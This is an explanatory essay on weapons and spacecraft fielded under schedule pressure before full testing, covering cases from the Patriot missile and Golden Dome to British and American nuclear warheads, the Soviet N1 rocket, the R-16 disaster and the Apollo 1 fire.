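The Patriot's prediction depended on the difference between two times, so the slow clock's error would nearly have cancelled out if it had affected both equally. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to help the Patriot track fast missiles, but had not used it everywhere in the software. The computer was therefore comparing an accurate time with an inaccurate one.

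The Army had expected crews to move the batteries often and run them for only a few hours at a time. A test that left one running for five days might have revealed the fault. Israeli crews noticed a loss of accuracy after eight hours and reported it on 11 February. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned crews about "very long" running times but did not say how long that was. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in about a minute. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

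The Army found and corrected the Patriot's fault in about two weeks because crews were using the system every day. Only tests could reveal such flaws in GMD, and its upgraded kill vehicle, which failed in December 2010, did not score its first hit until three and a half years later.

The 1991 Gulf War did not settle how well the Patriot worked. The Army eventually estimated that it had succeeded against more than 70% of the Scuds it engaged in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Patriots may have destroyed warheads in the other engagements too, but nobody had collected the data to show it.

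### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, to protect the country from every kind of missile attack, including those by Russia and China. He later put the cost at $175 billion and said he expected it to be "fully operational before the end of my term", which ends in January 2029, according to AP (2026).

The official plan is now slower. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in September 2026 that he would complete it in two stages. By 2028 he intends to connect existing equipment to defend against attacks by smaller hostile states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. The second stage, which will add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons, is due by 2035, six years after Trump's date. This account comes from the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*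 (2026).

Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years. Space-based interceptors would account for about 70% of the cost of buying it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a large Russian or Chinese attack could still overwhelm the system and that some missiles would get through.

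The two estimates cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says outsiders simply multiply the cost of older weapons, according to NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). But the Pentagon refused CBO's requests for briefings, so CBO had to price its own design. Some of the difference may also come from scaling back the original goal, since stopping a few missiles from a smaller country is much cheaper than stopping hundreds.

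The Golden Dome programme had held two large tests by August 2026, one in June at a missile range in New Mexico. The tests checked the software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Guetlein called them very promising but published few details. Testing the links early is sensible because they are most of what the first stage will add. The public information does not show whether they would work in an attack.

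Twelve contractors have also passed a first round of ground tests for the space-based interceptors. Guetlein described this round as a check of designs and components, and the contractors did not all have to demonstrate the same things. Flight tests begin in 2027, when each team must send an interceptor to a chosen point in space. Each team that succeeds will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will receive another $40 million. These flights will be early developmental tests, because reaching an empty point in space is much easier than hitting a warhead.

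The Space Force will pay for demonstrations of space-based interceptors first, and larger production contracts will follow only if the interceptors look feasible. This is a better order than GMD followed. But Guetlein's office will judge whether they are feasible, and it is also responsible for the schedule.

China may now add to the pressure to deploy early. It reportedly fired a weapon from a satellite at a missile in October 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*). It is not clear whether the test succeeded, and a satellite-tracking company could not confirm that the satellite's movements were linked to the reported test.

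Limited funding has so far held Golden Dome back more than fear of a rival has sped it up. By August, Guetlein's office had committed 90% of its funds (*Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says*, Aerospace America, 2026). Trump had asked for another $18 billion for 2027 through a special budget bill, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it. The office plans larger and more complex tests over the next year, but DefenseScoop reports that they depend on 2027 funding. If the money comes late, Guetlein will have to postpone the first stage or field it with fewer tests.

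## Nuclear weapons issued before their safety devices were proved

A nuclear weapon must always explode when its government orders it to and never explode otherwise. Engineers call these the "always" and "never" requirements, and a device that helps meet one can interfere with the other. For example, a safety catch that blocks the firing mechanism makes an accident less dangerous, but if the catch jams, the weapon is a dud.

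By the 1980s the Pentagon officially ranked its priorities for warheads. Nuclear safety came first and reliability fourth, after size and weight and the risk of scattering plutonium. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987) gives the full list. All three worked at Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear explosives.

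The delivery date was not on the list, but engineers felt bound by it too. Stevens (2001) writes in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* that his colleagues at Sandia, which engineered much of the rest of each weapon, took delivery dates "as absolute requirements" and, as far as he knew, never missed one.

### Violet Club

In the summer of 1954, Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb, after the United States had tested a thermonuclear device in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. The first British design was supposed to yield about a megaton (a million tons of TNT). In a 1957 test it yielded only 300 kilotons, and a modified version did no better.

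The Atomic Weapons Research Establishment combined parts of two other designs into a large fission bomb called Violet Club instead of waiting for a design that worked. The Royal Air Force began receiving it in 1958. Britain acted partly because it feared falling behind the Soviet Union, and partly because it was making more enriched uranium than it needed, at great cost, and the military chiefs disliked leaving the uranium in storage.

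AWRE never tested the warhead in a nuclear explosion. It knew that a fire or a road accident could crush the uranium core and start a chain reaction. Its remedy was to fill the hollow core with steel balls, 20,000 at first and later 133,000 smaller ones, which ground crews had to drain through a hole before take-off. AWRE told the RAF it was almost completely sure that the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion, but that it could not guarantee this without a trial.

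The crew could not run the bomber's engines while the balls were in the bomb, because nobody knew what the vibration would do. Once the balls were removed, the bomb was live, and the crew could neither jettison it nor safely land with it. The RAF therefore could not fly the bomb on exercises, keep it in the air on alert or move it to a remote base by air.

Crews had to wait for a real order to attack before they drained the balls. In exercises they never got a bomber away in less than 30 minutes, and at night in bad weather it usually took 90. A Soviet missile would have taken roughly half an hour to reach the United States and less to reach Britain, so a surprise attack could easily have caught the bombers on the ground. Frost could also freeze the balls together and make the bomb useless, so AWRE supplied an electric blanket.

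According to LABRATS, an organisation for people affected by nuclear tests, AWRE suggested that if a loaded aircraft caught fire, the area should be soaked with fire retardant while the crew lowered the bomb to the ground, either for a quick getaway or to put the balls back. In 1960, according to a much later newspaper report, someone removed the plug from a bomb and spilled all 133,000 balls onto a hangar floor. The RAF was so worried about this kind of accident that it asked to store the bombs upside down.

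The bomb was also weaker than the RAF had expected. AWRE first estimated the yield at 500 kilotons, which it described as "in the megaton range", and later reduced the estimate to 400. A Bomber Command officer complained that no commercial organisation would keep buying a device that "so patently fails to meet the requirement". Even 400 kilotons would have destroyed most of a city, so the shortfall mattered less than the half-hour it took to prepare the bomb.

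Published accounts disagree about how many Violet Clubs the RAF had. The usual figure is five, which fits a government file showing that the fifth and last was due by the end of May 1959. Another count is that 12 of the 37 warheads of this type served as Violet Clubs, but it is unreferenced, so five is the safer number.

The RAF withdrew the bombs by 1960 and moved their warheads into a better casing, Yellow Sun Mk 1, which stayed in service until 1963. The replacement warhead, Red Snow, entered service in 1961 and was based on the American W28, according to the RAF Museum's *Red Snow, Nuclear Warhead*. Britain had chosen that design in September 1958, less than a year before the Americans found that their own bomb of the same family might not be safe.

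### One-point safety

Early American weapons kept most of the nuclear material apart from the high explosive that sets it off. From the mid-1950s, designers made smaller weapons that sealed the two together. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), a history from the Los Alamos design laboratory, explains that mechanical separation then became difficult and in some cases impossible.

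Designers tried to make the new weapons safe without separating the nuclear material from the explosive. An accident such as a crash would probably set off the explosive at a single point. A weapon is "one-point safe" if detonation at any one point produces no significant nuclear yield.

The computers of the 1950s could not reliably predict one-point safety, so designers had to test it with real weapons. More than a third of the 29 tests Los Alamos ran on its new designs between 1955 and 1957 were safety tests. The last American test series before the moratorium, in September and October 1958, was almost entirely about one-point safety. Some designs seemed to pass and others failed, for reasons nobody understood.

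On 31 October 1958 the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear testing. The Soviet Union joined the moratorium a few days later, after two more tests. In June 1959 two Los Alamos designers worked out what had probably gone wrong in the safety tests. The result depended heavily on where the explosion started, and the tests had not always tried the worst starting point. Four weapon systems that had entered service in 1958 might therefore be unsafe.

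The military quickly stopped production of some weapons and severely restricted how crews could handle them. Miller and colleagues write that the B28 bomb was effectively grounded, and that Strategic Air Command suspended its missions in Europe at a time of high international tension.

### What the moratorium prevented

Los Alamos could not redesign the weapons and test them in the usual way, so President Eisenhower approved small underground experiments that used too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The laboratory carried out 35 of them, starting in January 1960. The largest released nuclear energy equal to the energy of 0.4 pounds of high explosive.

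These experiments could show whether a design was safe but not whether it would work. Luckily, Los Alamos had tested a safer version of one weapon already in service, at full power, before the moratorium, so it could retrofit the stockpile with that version. For another weapon, not yet in production, the designers could specify a safe version but had never tested one at full power. They delayed the weapon until well after testing resumed in September 1961, so delivery dates were not always absolute.

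The retrofit may have prevented a nuclear explosion in 1966, when an American bomber crashed near Palomares, Spain. High explosive in its bombs detonated when they hit the ground, scattering plutonium but producing no nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times more likely without the modification, but they do not give the baseline probability.

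The W52, a warhead for an Army missile, entered the stockpile in April 1962 without a full nuclear test of a design change made for safety. In 1959, two accidents with the type of high explosive in its original design had killed six people at Los Alamos. The laboratory switched to a less sensitive explosive and checked the new design with calculations and non-nuclear experiments. When Los Alamos later tested the warhead, the yield was a fraction of what the designers expected and too low to be militarily useful. The laboratory successfully tested a redesign within three months.

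The testing moratorium is only a partial excuse for the W52. Testing had been legal again for seven months when the warhead entered the stockpile, but its designers were confident enough to put off a test.

### The W47

The W47 was the warhead of the first Polaris missiles, which the US Navy launched from submarines. The original plan, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program*, was to have the first operational missile in 1963 and full capability by 1965. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, about two months after Livermore got the job of designing the warhead. The Navy moved up the missile's schedule, and the first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960.

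Livermore knew before the test moratorium that the warhead was not one-point safe. In a safety test shortly before it began, a version of the warhead exploded with a force of about 100 tons of TNT. The laboratory needed more tests to develop a safe primary, the part of the warhead that starts the nuclear explosion, but the moratorium prevented them.

It added a mechanical safety device instead, which had to move out of the way when the warhead armed itself. This was a reasonable choice given what the designers knew, because similar devices had worked in other weapons. Miller and colleagues report that the designers had every confidence in the W47.

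The device corroded, and when technicians checked a sample of stockpiled warheads, it had failed to finish arming in many of them. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was increasing with age. They give neither a percentage nor the date of the discovery.

The most often quoted estimate is that 50 to 75% of the warheads would have failed. Writers usually trace it to *Nuclear weapons safety* (Harvey and Michalowski, 1994), a study of the later Trident missile. Another common claim, generally made without a source, is that 75% of the more powerful model were unusable in 1966. Both figures are compatible with Livermore's "large fraction", but neither is reliable enough to treat as a measurement.

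Livermore's laboratory and its partners built about 1,060 W47s after an early batch of 300. The Navy withdrew that batch within months because of doubts about its reliability. The Navy reportedly never had more than 300 W47s in service at once. If 50 to 75% of those were duds, 150 to 225 warheads would not have worked, and a submarine with 16 missiles could have delivered only four to eight working warheads, even if every missile flew perfectly.

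A live test in May 1962 had given some reassurance. The submarine *Ethan Allen* fired a Polaris across the Pacific, and the missile's W47 warhead exploded as intended, despite having the safety system that Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, calls "troublesome". But even if half to three-quarters of the warheads had already been duds, a single test would have had a 25 to 50% chance of success. Engineers had also modified the test warhead beforehand, so it may not have been typical of the stockpile.

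The problem apparently lasted several years, from the first patrols in 1960 until at least 1966 if the later of the two common claims is right. Engineers found no practical way to repair the device, so Livermore replaced the primary with one that was one-point safe without it and confirmed the new design with a nuclear test. The W47 stayed in service until 1974.

The moratorium explains why the W47 had a mechanical device, but not why nobody noticed that the device would corrode. Engineers could have run the arming mechanism as often as they liked without a nuclear explosion, but they did not have years to watch it age because the Navy wanted the missile about three years early. Under the original schedule, Livermore would also have had more than a year of renewed testing before the first missiles entered service, perhaps enough to develop a safe primary. Nobody could have counted on that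 in 1958, when the end date of the moratorium was unknown.

Miller and colleagues used the W47 to argue against a ban on nuclear testing. They reported that a third of the weapon designs fielded since 1958 had needed nuclear tests after deployment to resolve problems. Critics replied that the faulty weapons had not been thoroughly tested before deployment. *Evaluation of the 1983 Rosengren report*, another Livermore paper, examines whether the faults that opponents of a ban often cited showed a need to keep testing weapons that had been thoroughly tested. The W47 supports the critics, because its designers chose its safety device to avoid tests they were not allowed to do. Miller and colleagues answered that no weapon is ever thoroughly tested, since it is impractical to test one under every condition.

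### One in a million

One-point safety became a numerical rule in 1968. If the high explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of high explosive must be less than one in a million. The W47's failed safety test had produced about 50,000 times that yield.

No test programme could prove that a weapon meets this one-in-a-million standard, because it would take about three million tests without a failure to show it with 95% confidence (0.999999ⁿ = 0.05). According to Miller and colleagues, designers usually tested a weapon fewer than ten times in its life. They had to rely on calculations, backed by a few tests at the points they thought most dangerous. In 1958 they had misjudged which points were most dangerous.

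The rule also requires a warhead to be one-point safe without a mechanical device. This prevents designers from repeating the W47's compromise, but the physicist Kidder wrote in *Report to Congress* (1991) that it might need changing. A one-point-safe weapon can still produce a large nuclear explosion if an accident sets off its explosive at several points almost simultaneously. A mechanical device can prevent that too, so a weapon with a good device could be safer than one that only satisfies the rule.

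Even under the pressure of the missile race, designers and officers generally put safety first when they knew of a problem. They added the safety device to the W47, grounded the B28 and delayed the weapon whose safe version they couldn't test. They were much worse at finding problems before deployment. Miller and colleagues list six weapons, including the W47 and a warhead for the first Minuteman missiles, that needed nuclear tests after deployment to improve their one-point safety.

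Other safety improvements also reached older weapons slowly. In 1991 Kidder graded 31 types of American weapon that were in the stockpile or had recently begun to leave it. Twelve had none of the three modern features he looked for: better electrical isolation, explosive that is hard to set off by accident, and a fire-resistant casing for the plutonium.

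## Launch vehicles flown without full ground tests

Unlike the designers of the W47 warhead, the builders of the N1, the Soviet Moon rocket, were free to run the test they needed. But they decided not to build a stand for firing its first stage on the ground before flight. They launched four N1s between 1969 and 1972, and all four failed before the first stage finished firing.

### What a stage firing can find

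An engine tested alone on a stand has a steady supply of propellant. In a rocket stage, it shares tanks, pipes and power cables with other engines, and they all shake and heat one another. If several engines shut down suddenly, the propellant flowing towards them stops abruptly, and the pressure wave can travel through the pipes to engines that are still running. The control system has to monitor every engine and react within a fraction of a second if one malfunctions.

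A static firing of the complete stage tests all of this together, and engineers can inspect the hardware afterwards. But it cannot reproduce a whole flight, because a stage bolted to a stand can't roll or bounce, has no air rushing past it, and never reaches a vacuum.

### Why the N1 had thirty engines

Sergei Korolev's 1962 design had a ring of 24 engines on the first stage, each with 150 tons of thrust. The American Saturn V needed only five, because each produced about 680 tons. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, offered to build engines with up to 600 tons of thrust, but only for toxic propellants that could be stored at ordinary temperatures. Korolev wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene, which were cheaper, safer and able to lift more.

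According to *Fighting Each Other*, an expert commission sided with Korolev in July 1962, and Glushko refused to build oxygen engines for the rocket. Korolev gave the work to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau designed aircraft engines and had never flown a rocket engine. One advantage of the ring of smaller engines was that the rocket could steer by running the engines on one side harder than those on the other.

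The number of engines on the N1 rose to 30 because the lunar ship was too heavy. Chertok (2011), one of Korolev's deputies, explains in his memoir *Rockets and People* that the engineers first planned to assemble the ship in orbit from three N1 launches of 75 tons each. Korolev gave this up for a cheaper and simpler plan with one launch, which had to lift about 95 tons. The Americans got extra lift from liquid-hydrogen engines in their upper stages, but the Soviet Union had none ready. Korolev's engineers therefore made several changes to the N1, the biggest of which was adding six engines inside the existing ring.

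### The missing test stand

Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, demanded test stands that could fire every stage, including the first with all its engines. Gleb Tabakov, who ran the main Soviet site for rocket firings, agreed. But the first stage was about 17 metres wide, too big to move by rail, ship or aircraft, so workers had to assemble it at the launch site in Kazakhstan. Its test stand would have to be there too, unless one of the two launch pads could also serve as the stand.

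Voskresensky roughly estimated that preparing for full ground tests of the N1 would cost 100 million roubles and take at least three to four years. In December 1964 Korolev told Chertok that testing could not begin before 1968, by which time the government expected a Moon landing, and that they had no right to raise the question if they wanted to build the N1 at all. Chertok reconstructed this conversation from memory many years later. He admits that he and the other deputies sympathised with Voskresensky but did not dare to support him in public. Voskresensky said he would have nothing more to do with the N1, and he died in 1965.

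A ground test stand for the N1's first stage would have cost about 2% of the programme's 4.5 billion roubles. It might not have caused much delay either, because the first N1 did not fly until February 1969 and a stand ordered in 1964 could have been ready in time to test that rocket's first stage.

Korolev's bureau adapted existing test stands for the N1's upper stages. Before the first flight, engineers fired the second stage once, with all eight engines, and the third stage three times. No N1 flew long enough to ignite either stage.

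### Two engines out of every six

Each of Kuznetsov's early engines could be fired only once, so an engine that had been tested could not be flown. The factory delivered the engines in batches of six. A military inspector chose two from each batch for a test firing, and if both worked, the other four went into a rocket without having been fired. By contrast, Chertok says every engine on a Saturn had already been fired three times.

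Sampling is a good way to find a fault that affects a whole batch, such as a bad alloy, but a poor way to find one badly assembled engine. Suppose a batch contains one defective engine that would certainly fail if fired. Two times out of three, the inspector doesn't choose that engine, so the batch passes and the engine goes into a rocket. Even a batch with two defective engines passes 40% of the time.

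Ivan Raikov, an engine specialist whom Korolev's bureau had sent to Kuznetsov's factory, wanted batches of eight engines, with four from each batch test-fired. That would still miss a single defective engine half the time, and it would use up one engine for every engine delivered. Each N1 needed 42 engines for its three main stages, and the test programme called for 12 rockets, so the factory would have had to build about 1,000 engines, half of them for testing. Raikov and his colleagues persuaded Kuznetsov's engineers to start work on an engine that could be fired several times, but Raikov expected this to take about two years.

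### Spare thrust

If each of the N1's 30 engines worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, all 30 would work only 74% of the time (0.99³⁰). But the rocket had about 25% more thrust than it required and could lose two pairs of engines even at lift-off.

Chertok was in charge of KORD, the system for shutting down faulty engines. It measured the pressure in each engine's combustion chamber, the speed of the turbopump that fed in the propellant, and the temperature and pressure pulsations of the gas that drove the pump. If any of these went outside its limits, KORD shut down that engine and the one opposite it to keep the thrust balanced. The remaining engines then ran at higher thrust and for longer.

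If each engine is 99% reliable, a pair survives 98.01% of the time (0.99²), and a rocket with 15 pairs has a 99.7% chance of losing no more than two. Spare thrust therefore helps greatly, but only if a failing engine stops without damaging its neighbours. The KORD engine control system and the flight controls needed four or five hundredths of a second to stop an engine, while a fire in an oxygen pump could destroy one in less than a hundredth.

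| Reliability of each engine | All 30 work | At most two pairs lost, no explosions | The same, if half of all failures are explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 99.7% | 86% |
| 95% | 21% | 83% | 45% |

The last column assumes that any explosion destroys the rocket. All these figures also assume that KORD never shuts down a healthy engine, but it did so on the first flight.

### The first flight, February 1969

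Before the launch, the Soviet space industry's main research institute estimated the N1's chances of success from the failure records of 30 earlier missiles and rockets. The estimate for the whole mission was barely 1%, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*. The institute's director, Yuri Mozzhorin, thought presenting that figure would be political suicide. He had his staff leave out failures caused by poor quality control and operators' mistakes, which raised the estimate to 67%.

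Even this was too low for the commission that had to approve the launch. Nikolai Pilyugin, who was responsible for the flight controls, proposed ignoring the historical record and relying on personal assurances from the chief designers, and most members agreed. General Kurushin, the commander of the launch range, objected because of the many unsolved faults in the rocket and its ground equipment. He gave way after officials promised to correct them.

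The Soviet N1 moon rocket lifted off on 21 February 1969. Its engine control system, KORD, had already misread an electrical disturbance as a pump spinning too fast, and within the first second it shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it. The rocket had enough spare thrust to continue. Six seconds into the flight, vibration broke a small pipe on another engine, and at 25 seconds a second pipe broke and sprayed kerosene into the hot gas leaking from the first. A fire started at 55 seconds and burned through the cable insulation. Current leaked into KORD's wiring, and at 68.7 seconds KORD shut down all the engines that were still running.

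Firing the stage on the ground would very probably have revealed these faults, since the electrical disturbance came at ignition and the first pipe broke just after liftoff. Chertok agrees. He had some reason to blame the lack of a test stand, because his own system, KORD, had shut down the engines, but he is frank about KORD's mistakes.

One part of the rocket, its turbine-driven electrical generators, had been thoroughly tested on the ground. Their makers ran test versions for about 4,000 hours, although the generators had to work for a flight of only 12 minutes, and ignored officials' complaints about missed deadlines. Vasily Mishin, who took over after Korolev died in 1966, at first blamed the generators for the crash. Searchers dug them out of the wreckage, and they started again after minor repairs.

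### The second flight, July 1969

Engineers separated KORD's cables from the power cables and wrapped the engines in asbestos. On 29 May Vladimir Barmin, who had designed the launch pads, pointed out that the first rocket's engines could just as easily have shut down over the pad. He wanted to prevent any shutdown during the first 15 to 20 seconds of flight, but there was no time to make the change before the next launch.

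On 3 July an engine exploded a quarter of a second before lift-off. The rocket rose about 200 metres as its other engines shut down. The one engine still running tipped it over, and it fell onto the pad 23 seconds into the flight. Smithsonian magazine puts the force of the explosion on impact at 250 tons of TNT and the resulting delay at two years.

Investigators blamed the explosion on a turbopump, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *Failed swan song of the Soviet Moon rocket*. In 1967, two years before one probably destroyed the pad, Raikov had warned Chertok that the oxygen pumps were dangerous. One theory was that under heavy load the pump's rotor shifted and scraped its housing, which in pure oxygen is enough to cause an explosion. A stage firing might not have set off this particular explosion, but firing every engine before flight would have given the engineers a better chance of finding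 a bad pump.

### The third and fourth flights

For the N1's third flight, on 27 June 1971, engineers blocked any engine shutdown for the first 50 seconds, much as Barmin had wanted. Exhaust from the 30 engines and air swirling around the base made the rocket roll, and the small steering nozzles were too weak to stop it. The rocket began to break up, and its engines shut down at 50.1 seconds, which RussianSpaceWeb's *The N1 Moon rocket* gives as the time of failure. It crashed well away from the pad. Sensors on a test stand could have measured some of the twisting force, but not the part caused by air flowing past a moving rocket.

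The fourth N1 had stronger steering engines and a fire-suppression system. On 23 November 1972 it flew normally for almost 107 seconds. Then, seven seconds before the first stage was due to finish firing, engine No. 4 blew up. Data from an engine on the other side of the rocket, 14 metres away, stopped 0.03 seconds later, so KORD had no time to respond.

The investigating commission concluded that the oxygen pump in engine No. 4 had burned through. Kuznetsov argued instead that the planned but sudden shutdown of the six inner engines about 12 seconds earlier had sent a shock through the propellant pipes and broken them. He walked out of the final meeting in July 1973. Most of the evidence was against him, because the first signs of trouble came from engine No. 4, but the commission told engineers to find a gentler way of shutting down the engines on the next rocket. With a full-size test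 stand, engineers could have settled the disagreement by running all 30 engines and shutting down six.

The government cancelled the programme in May 1974, with a fifth rocket almost finished. Kuznetsov's bureau kept about 150 of its engines in storage, and an American company bought some three dozen in the 1990s. These improved engines could be tested before flight. They worked on the first four flights of the American Antares rocket, but in October 2014 an oxygen pump exploded seconds after lift-off. The pump may have been very hard to make safe, and forty years in storage probably added to the risk.

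### The Saturn V

NASA also hurried the testing of the Saturn V. Its designers, under Wernher von Braun, had planned to fly the first stage with dummy stages on top and add live ones on later flights. In November 1963 George Mueller, the new head of NASA's crewed programme, ordered an all-up test instead, in which the first flight would carry all live stages and a real spacecraft. He saw no other way to reach the Moon by the end of the decade. He also argued that engineers would learn nothing about the real stages from a successful flight with dummy ones.

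The important difference between the successful Saturn V and the failed N1 was ground testing. Both rockets first flew with all their stages live, so all-up testing does not explain the different outcomes. NASA first fired the Saturn V's five main engines together in April 1965, two and a half years before the first flight, and it fired every stage before launching it. When unstable burning destroyed an early engine, engineers redesigned the part that sprays in the propellants. They then set off small bombs inside running engines to check that the burning would steady itself.

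Some of the ground failures would have been disasters in flight. In January 1967, a Saturn V third stage blew up on its test stand in California shortly before a planned firing. Investigators found that a supplier had welded a helium bottle with the wrong metal. NASA had intended the stage for the third Saturn V, which became the first to carry astronauts.

The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967 and did almost everything its designers wanted, including restarting its third-stage engine in space. The second, on 4 April 1968, had three serious problems:

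- The first stage shook lengthwise about five times a second for roughly half a minute. The vibration changed the pressure in the oxygen pipes, which made the thrust rise and fall and kept the vibration going.
- One of the second stage's five engines failed. Someone had crossed two wires, so the command to close its oxygen valve went to a healthy engine, which also stopped.
- The third-stage engine would not restart.

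The ground tests had missed all three faults. A stage bolted to a stand cannot shake as it does in free flight, and the crossed wires did no harm until an engine failed. In both the second and third stages, a fuel line to an engine's igniter had broken. During ground tests, air had frozen onto the cold, flexible part of the line and damped its vibration. There was no air to freeze in space, so the line vibrated until it broke.

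Even so, the rocket reached orbit and sent back enough data for engineers to find the causes. They added helium to the oxygen pipes as a shock absorber, replaced the flexible fuel lines and corrected the wiring. NASA put a crew on the next Saturn V that December. All 13 Saturn Vs reached orbit, while all four N1 launches failed.

### A late start, too little money and feuding designers

The N1's four failures are weak evidence about what it might have become. A rocket that works half the time has a one in sixteen chance of failing four times in a row. Kuznetsov's engineers were also correcting faults, and each of the last two flights lasted longer than the one before. The Saturn V's record is much better evidence that a huge rocket could succeed on a tight schedule if its builders tested it thoroughly on the ground.

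The late decision to attempt a landing certainly hurt the N1. In December 1966 Mozzhorin told senior officials that even with immediate full funding, test flights could not begin until the end of 1969, and probably not until 1970. He also said that much more ground testing would save money in the end. Dmitry Ustinov, the Communist Party's overseer of the arms industry, was furious. The first N1 flew in February 1969, ten months before the earliest date Mozzhorin had given, without the tests he had asked for.

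Money was at least as serious a problem. The armed forces paid for most Soviet rockets but had no use for the N1. Marshal Grechko, who became defence minister in 1967, said he was against flights to the Moon and refused to provide people or money. Korolev's side had understated the cost to avoid frightening the leadership, which made it harder to ask for a test stand later. According to Mozzhorin's figures, by 1966 the N1 needed a funding increase five times as large as the combined budget of all other Soviet space programmes.

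*Fighting Each Other* puts more weight on the feud between Korolev and Glushko, which left the N1's engines to Kuznetsov's bureau, which had no experience with rockets. Kuznetsov also struggled to get time on test stands, because Glushko's missile engines occupied most of them. Glushko kept attacking the N1 and promoting rival rockets, and in the mid-1960s the government paid for design work on one of them. But after he took over Korolev's old bureau in 1974, he proposed a series of giant rockets that burned oxygen and kerosene, the propellants Korolev had chosen. Korolev's choice was therefore probably sound, even if the early engines were not.

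The race to the Moon does not fully explain why the Soviet Union flew its N1 Moon rocket without first firing a complete first stage on the ground. After the Americans landed in July 1969, the Soviet Union launched two more N1s over the next three and a half years, still without such a test, although engineers by then had time to build a stand. They were used to finding faults in flight, which had worked well enough with smaller and cheaper missiles.

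Haste mattered most in 1964, when Korolev turned down the test stand partly because it would be ready too late. The shortage of money made that decision much harder to avoid, and habit was part of the reason nobody reversed it.

### The R-16 fire

Ignoring safety rules had already caused a far deadlier launch-pad accident in the Soviet missile programme. The first Soviet ICBM took up to 20 hours to prepare. Its successor, the R-16, used propellants that could stay in the missile, but they were poisonous and ignited on contact with each other. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to fly the R-16 before the anniversary of the Russian Revolution on 7 November 1960.

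On 23 October, with the first R-16 fuelled on its pad, an electrical fault burst the wrong seals and let propellant into an engine's pipes. The safe course was to drain the tanks and take the missile away for repair, but that would have missed the anniversary. The propellants would also start corroding the missile's seals within about two days. Nedelin and the launch commission decided to repair the missile on the pad, still fully fuelled.

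The rules required everyone without a task to leave the area, but a large crowd of soldiers, engineers and officials stayed around the missile the next day. Nedelin sat on a chair close to it. About half an hour before the planned launch, technicians reset a switch that controlled the order of events in flight, and the switch sent a start command to the second-stage engine. Because the seals had burst and the batteries were connected, nothing stopped the engine from firing into the full tanks below.

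Published death tolls range from 54, in a Soviet magazine in 1989, to 126. *Fighting Each Other* gives nearly 90, many of them poisoned by the propellants. An official list drawn up soon after the fire had 74 names, and more people died later in hospital. The dead included Nedelin and Lev Grishin, a senior official who had tried to reconcile Korolev and Glushko that summer. The government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash.

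A missed seal or a badly wired switch could also have occurred in an unhurried programme. The number of deaths depended on how many people were standing next to a fuelled missile. Nobody died when the second N1 fell back onto its pad in 1969 with about 2,500 tons of propellant, because the range had cleared the area and the launch team was in a bunker.

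## Crewed spacecraft flown to meet a date

On 27 January 1967, a fire in the cabin of an Apollo spacecraft killed three American astronauts, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee. They were rehearsing a launch due on 21 February. Unlike the R-16, whose tanks were known to be full, their rocket was unfuelled, and NASA did not class the test as hazardous.

The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 in April 1967, three months after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground test, and its pilot died on landing. In December 1968 NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon after just over four months of planning, and the crew came home safely. All three missions were prepared in a hurry, so the race to the Moon cannot by itself explain why only Apollo 8 went well.

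### The Apollo 1 fire

The cabin contained pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the normal air pressure of 14.7. Air is about 21% oxygen, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air. Materials that burn slowly in air can burn fiercely in such an atmosphere. NASA's *Report of Apollo 204 Review Board* called the conditions "extremely hazardous" and found many combustible materials close to possible sources of ignition.

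The board never established for certain what started the fire, but thought the most likely cause was an electrical arc near the floor, where power wires ran past the equipment that controlled the cabin's air. It found faults in the design, manufacture and installation of the wiring. Joints in the cooling system often leaked, and the coolant could burn.

The astronauts could not get out because the inner hatch opened inwards and the pressure in the cabin held it shut. Even before the fire, the extra two pounds per square inch pushed on each square foot of the hatch with nearly 290 pounds of force. The fire raised the pressure until the cabin burst, and the crew lost consciousness soon afterwards. Rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches, according to a congressional committee's report published by NASA.

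No fire or medical teams were standing by. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, explains that the launch centre did not take its usual precautions because NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. The only explanation the committee received was that officials believed they had removed every source of ignition.

The board's eleven findings contain nothing about schedule pressure. But some of them describe the kind of disorder that a hurried programme tends to produce:

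- The contractor delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and engineers issued another 623 after delivery.
- The test team received 209 pages of revised procedures at 5:30 the evening before the test, and four more pages that morning.
- Managers agreed orally to go ahead, although nobody had completed and signed the list of jobs to finish before the test.
- The cabin contained equipment that nobody had certified.

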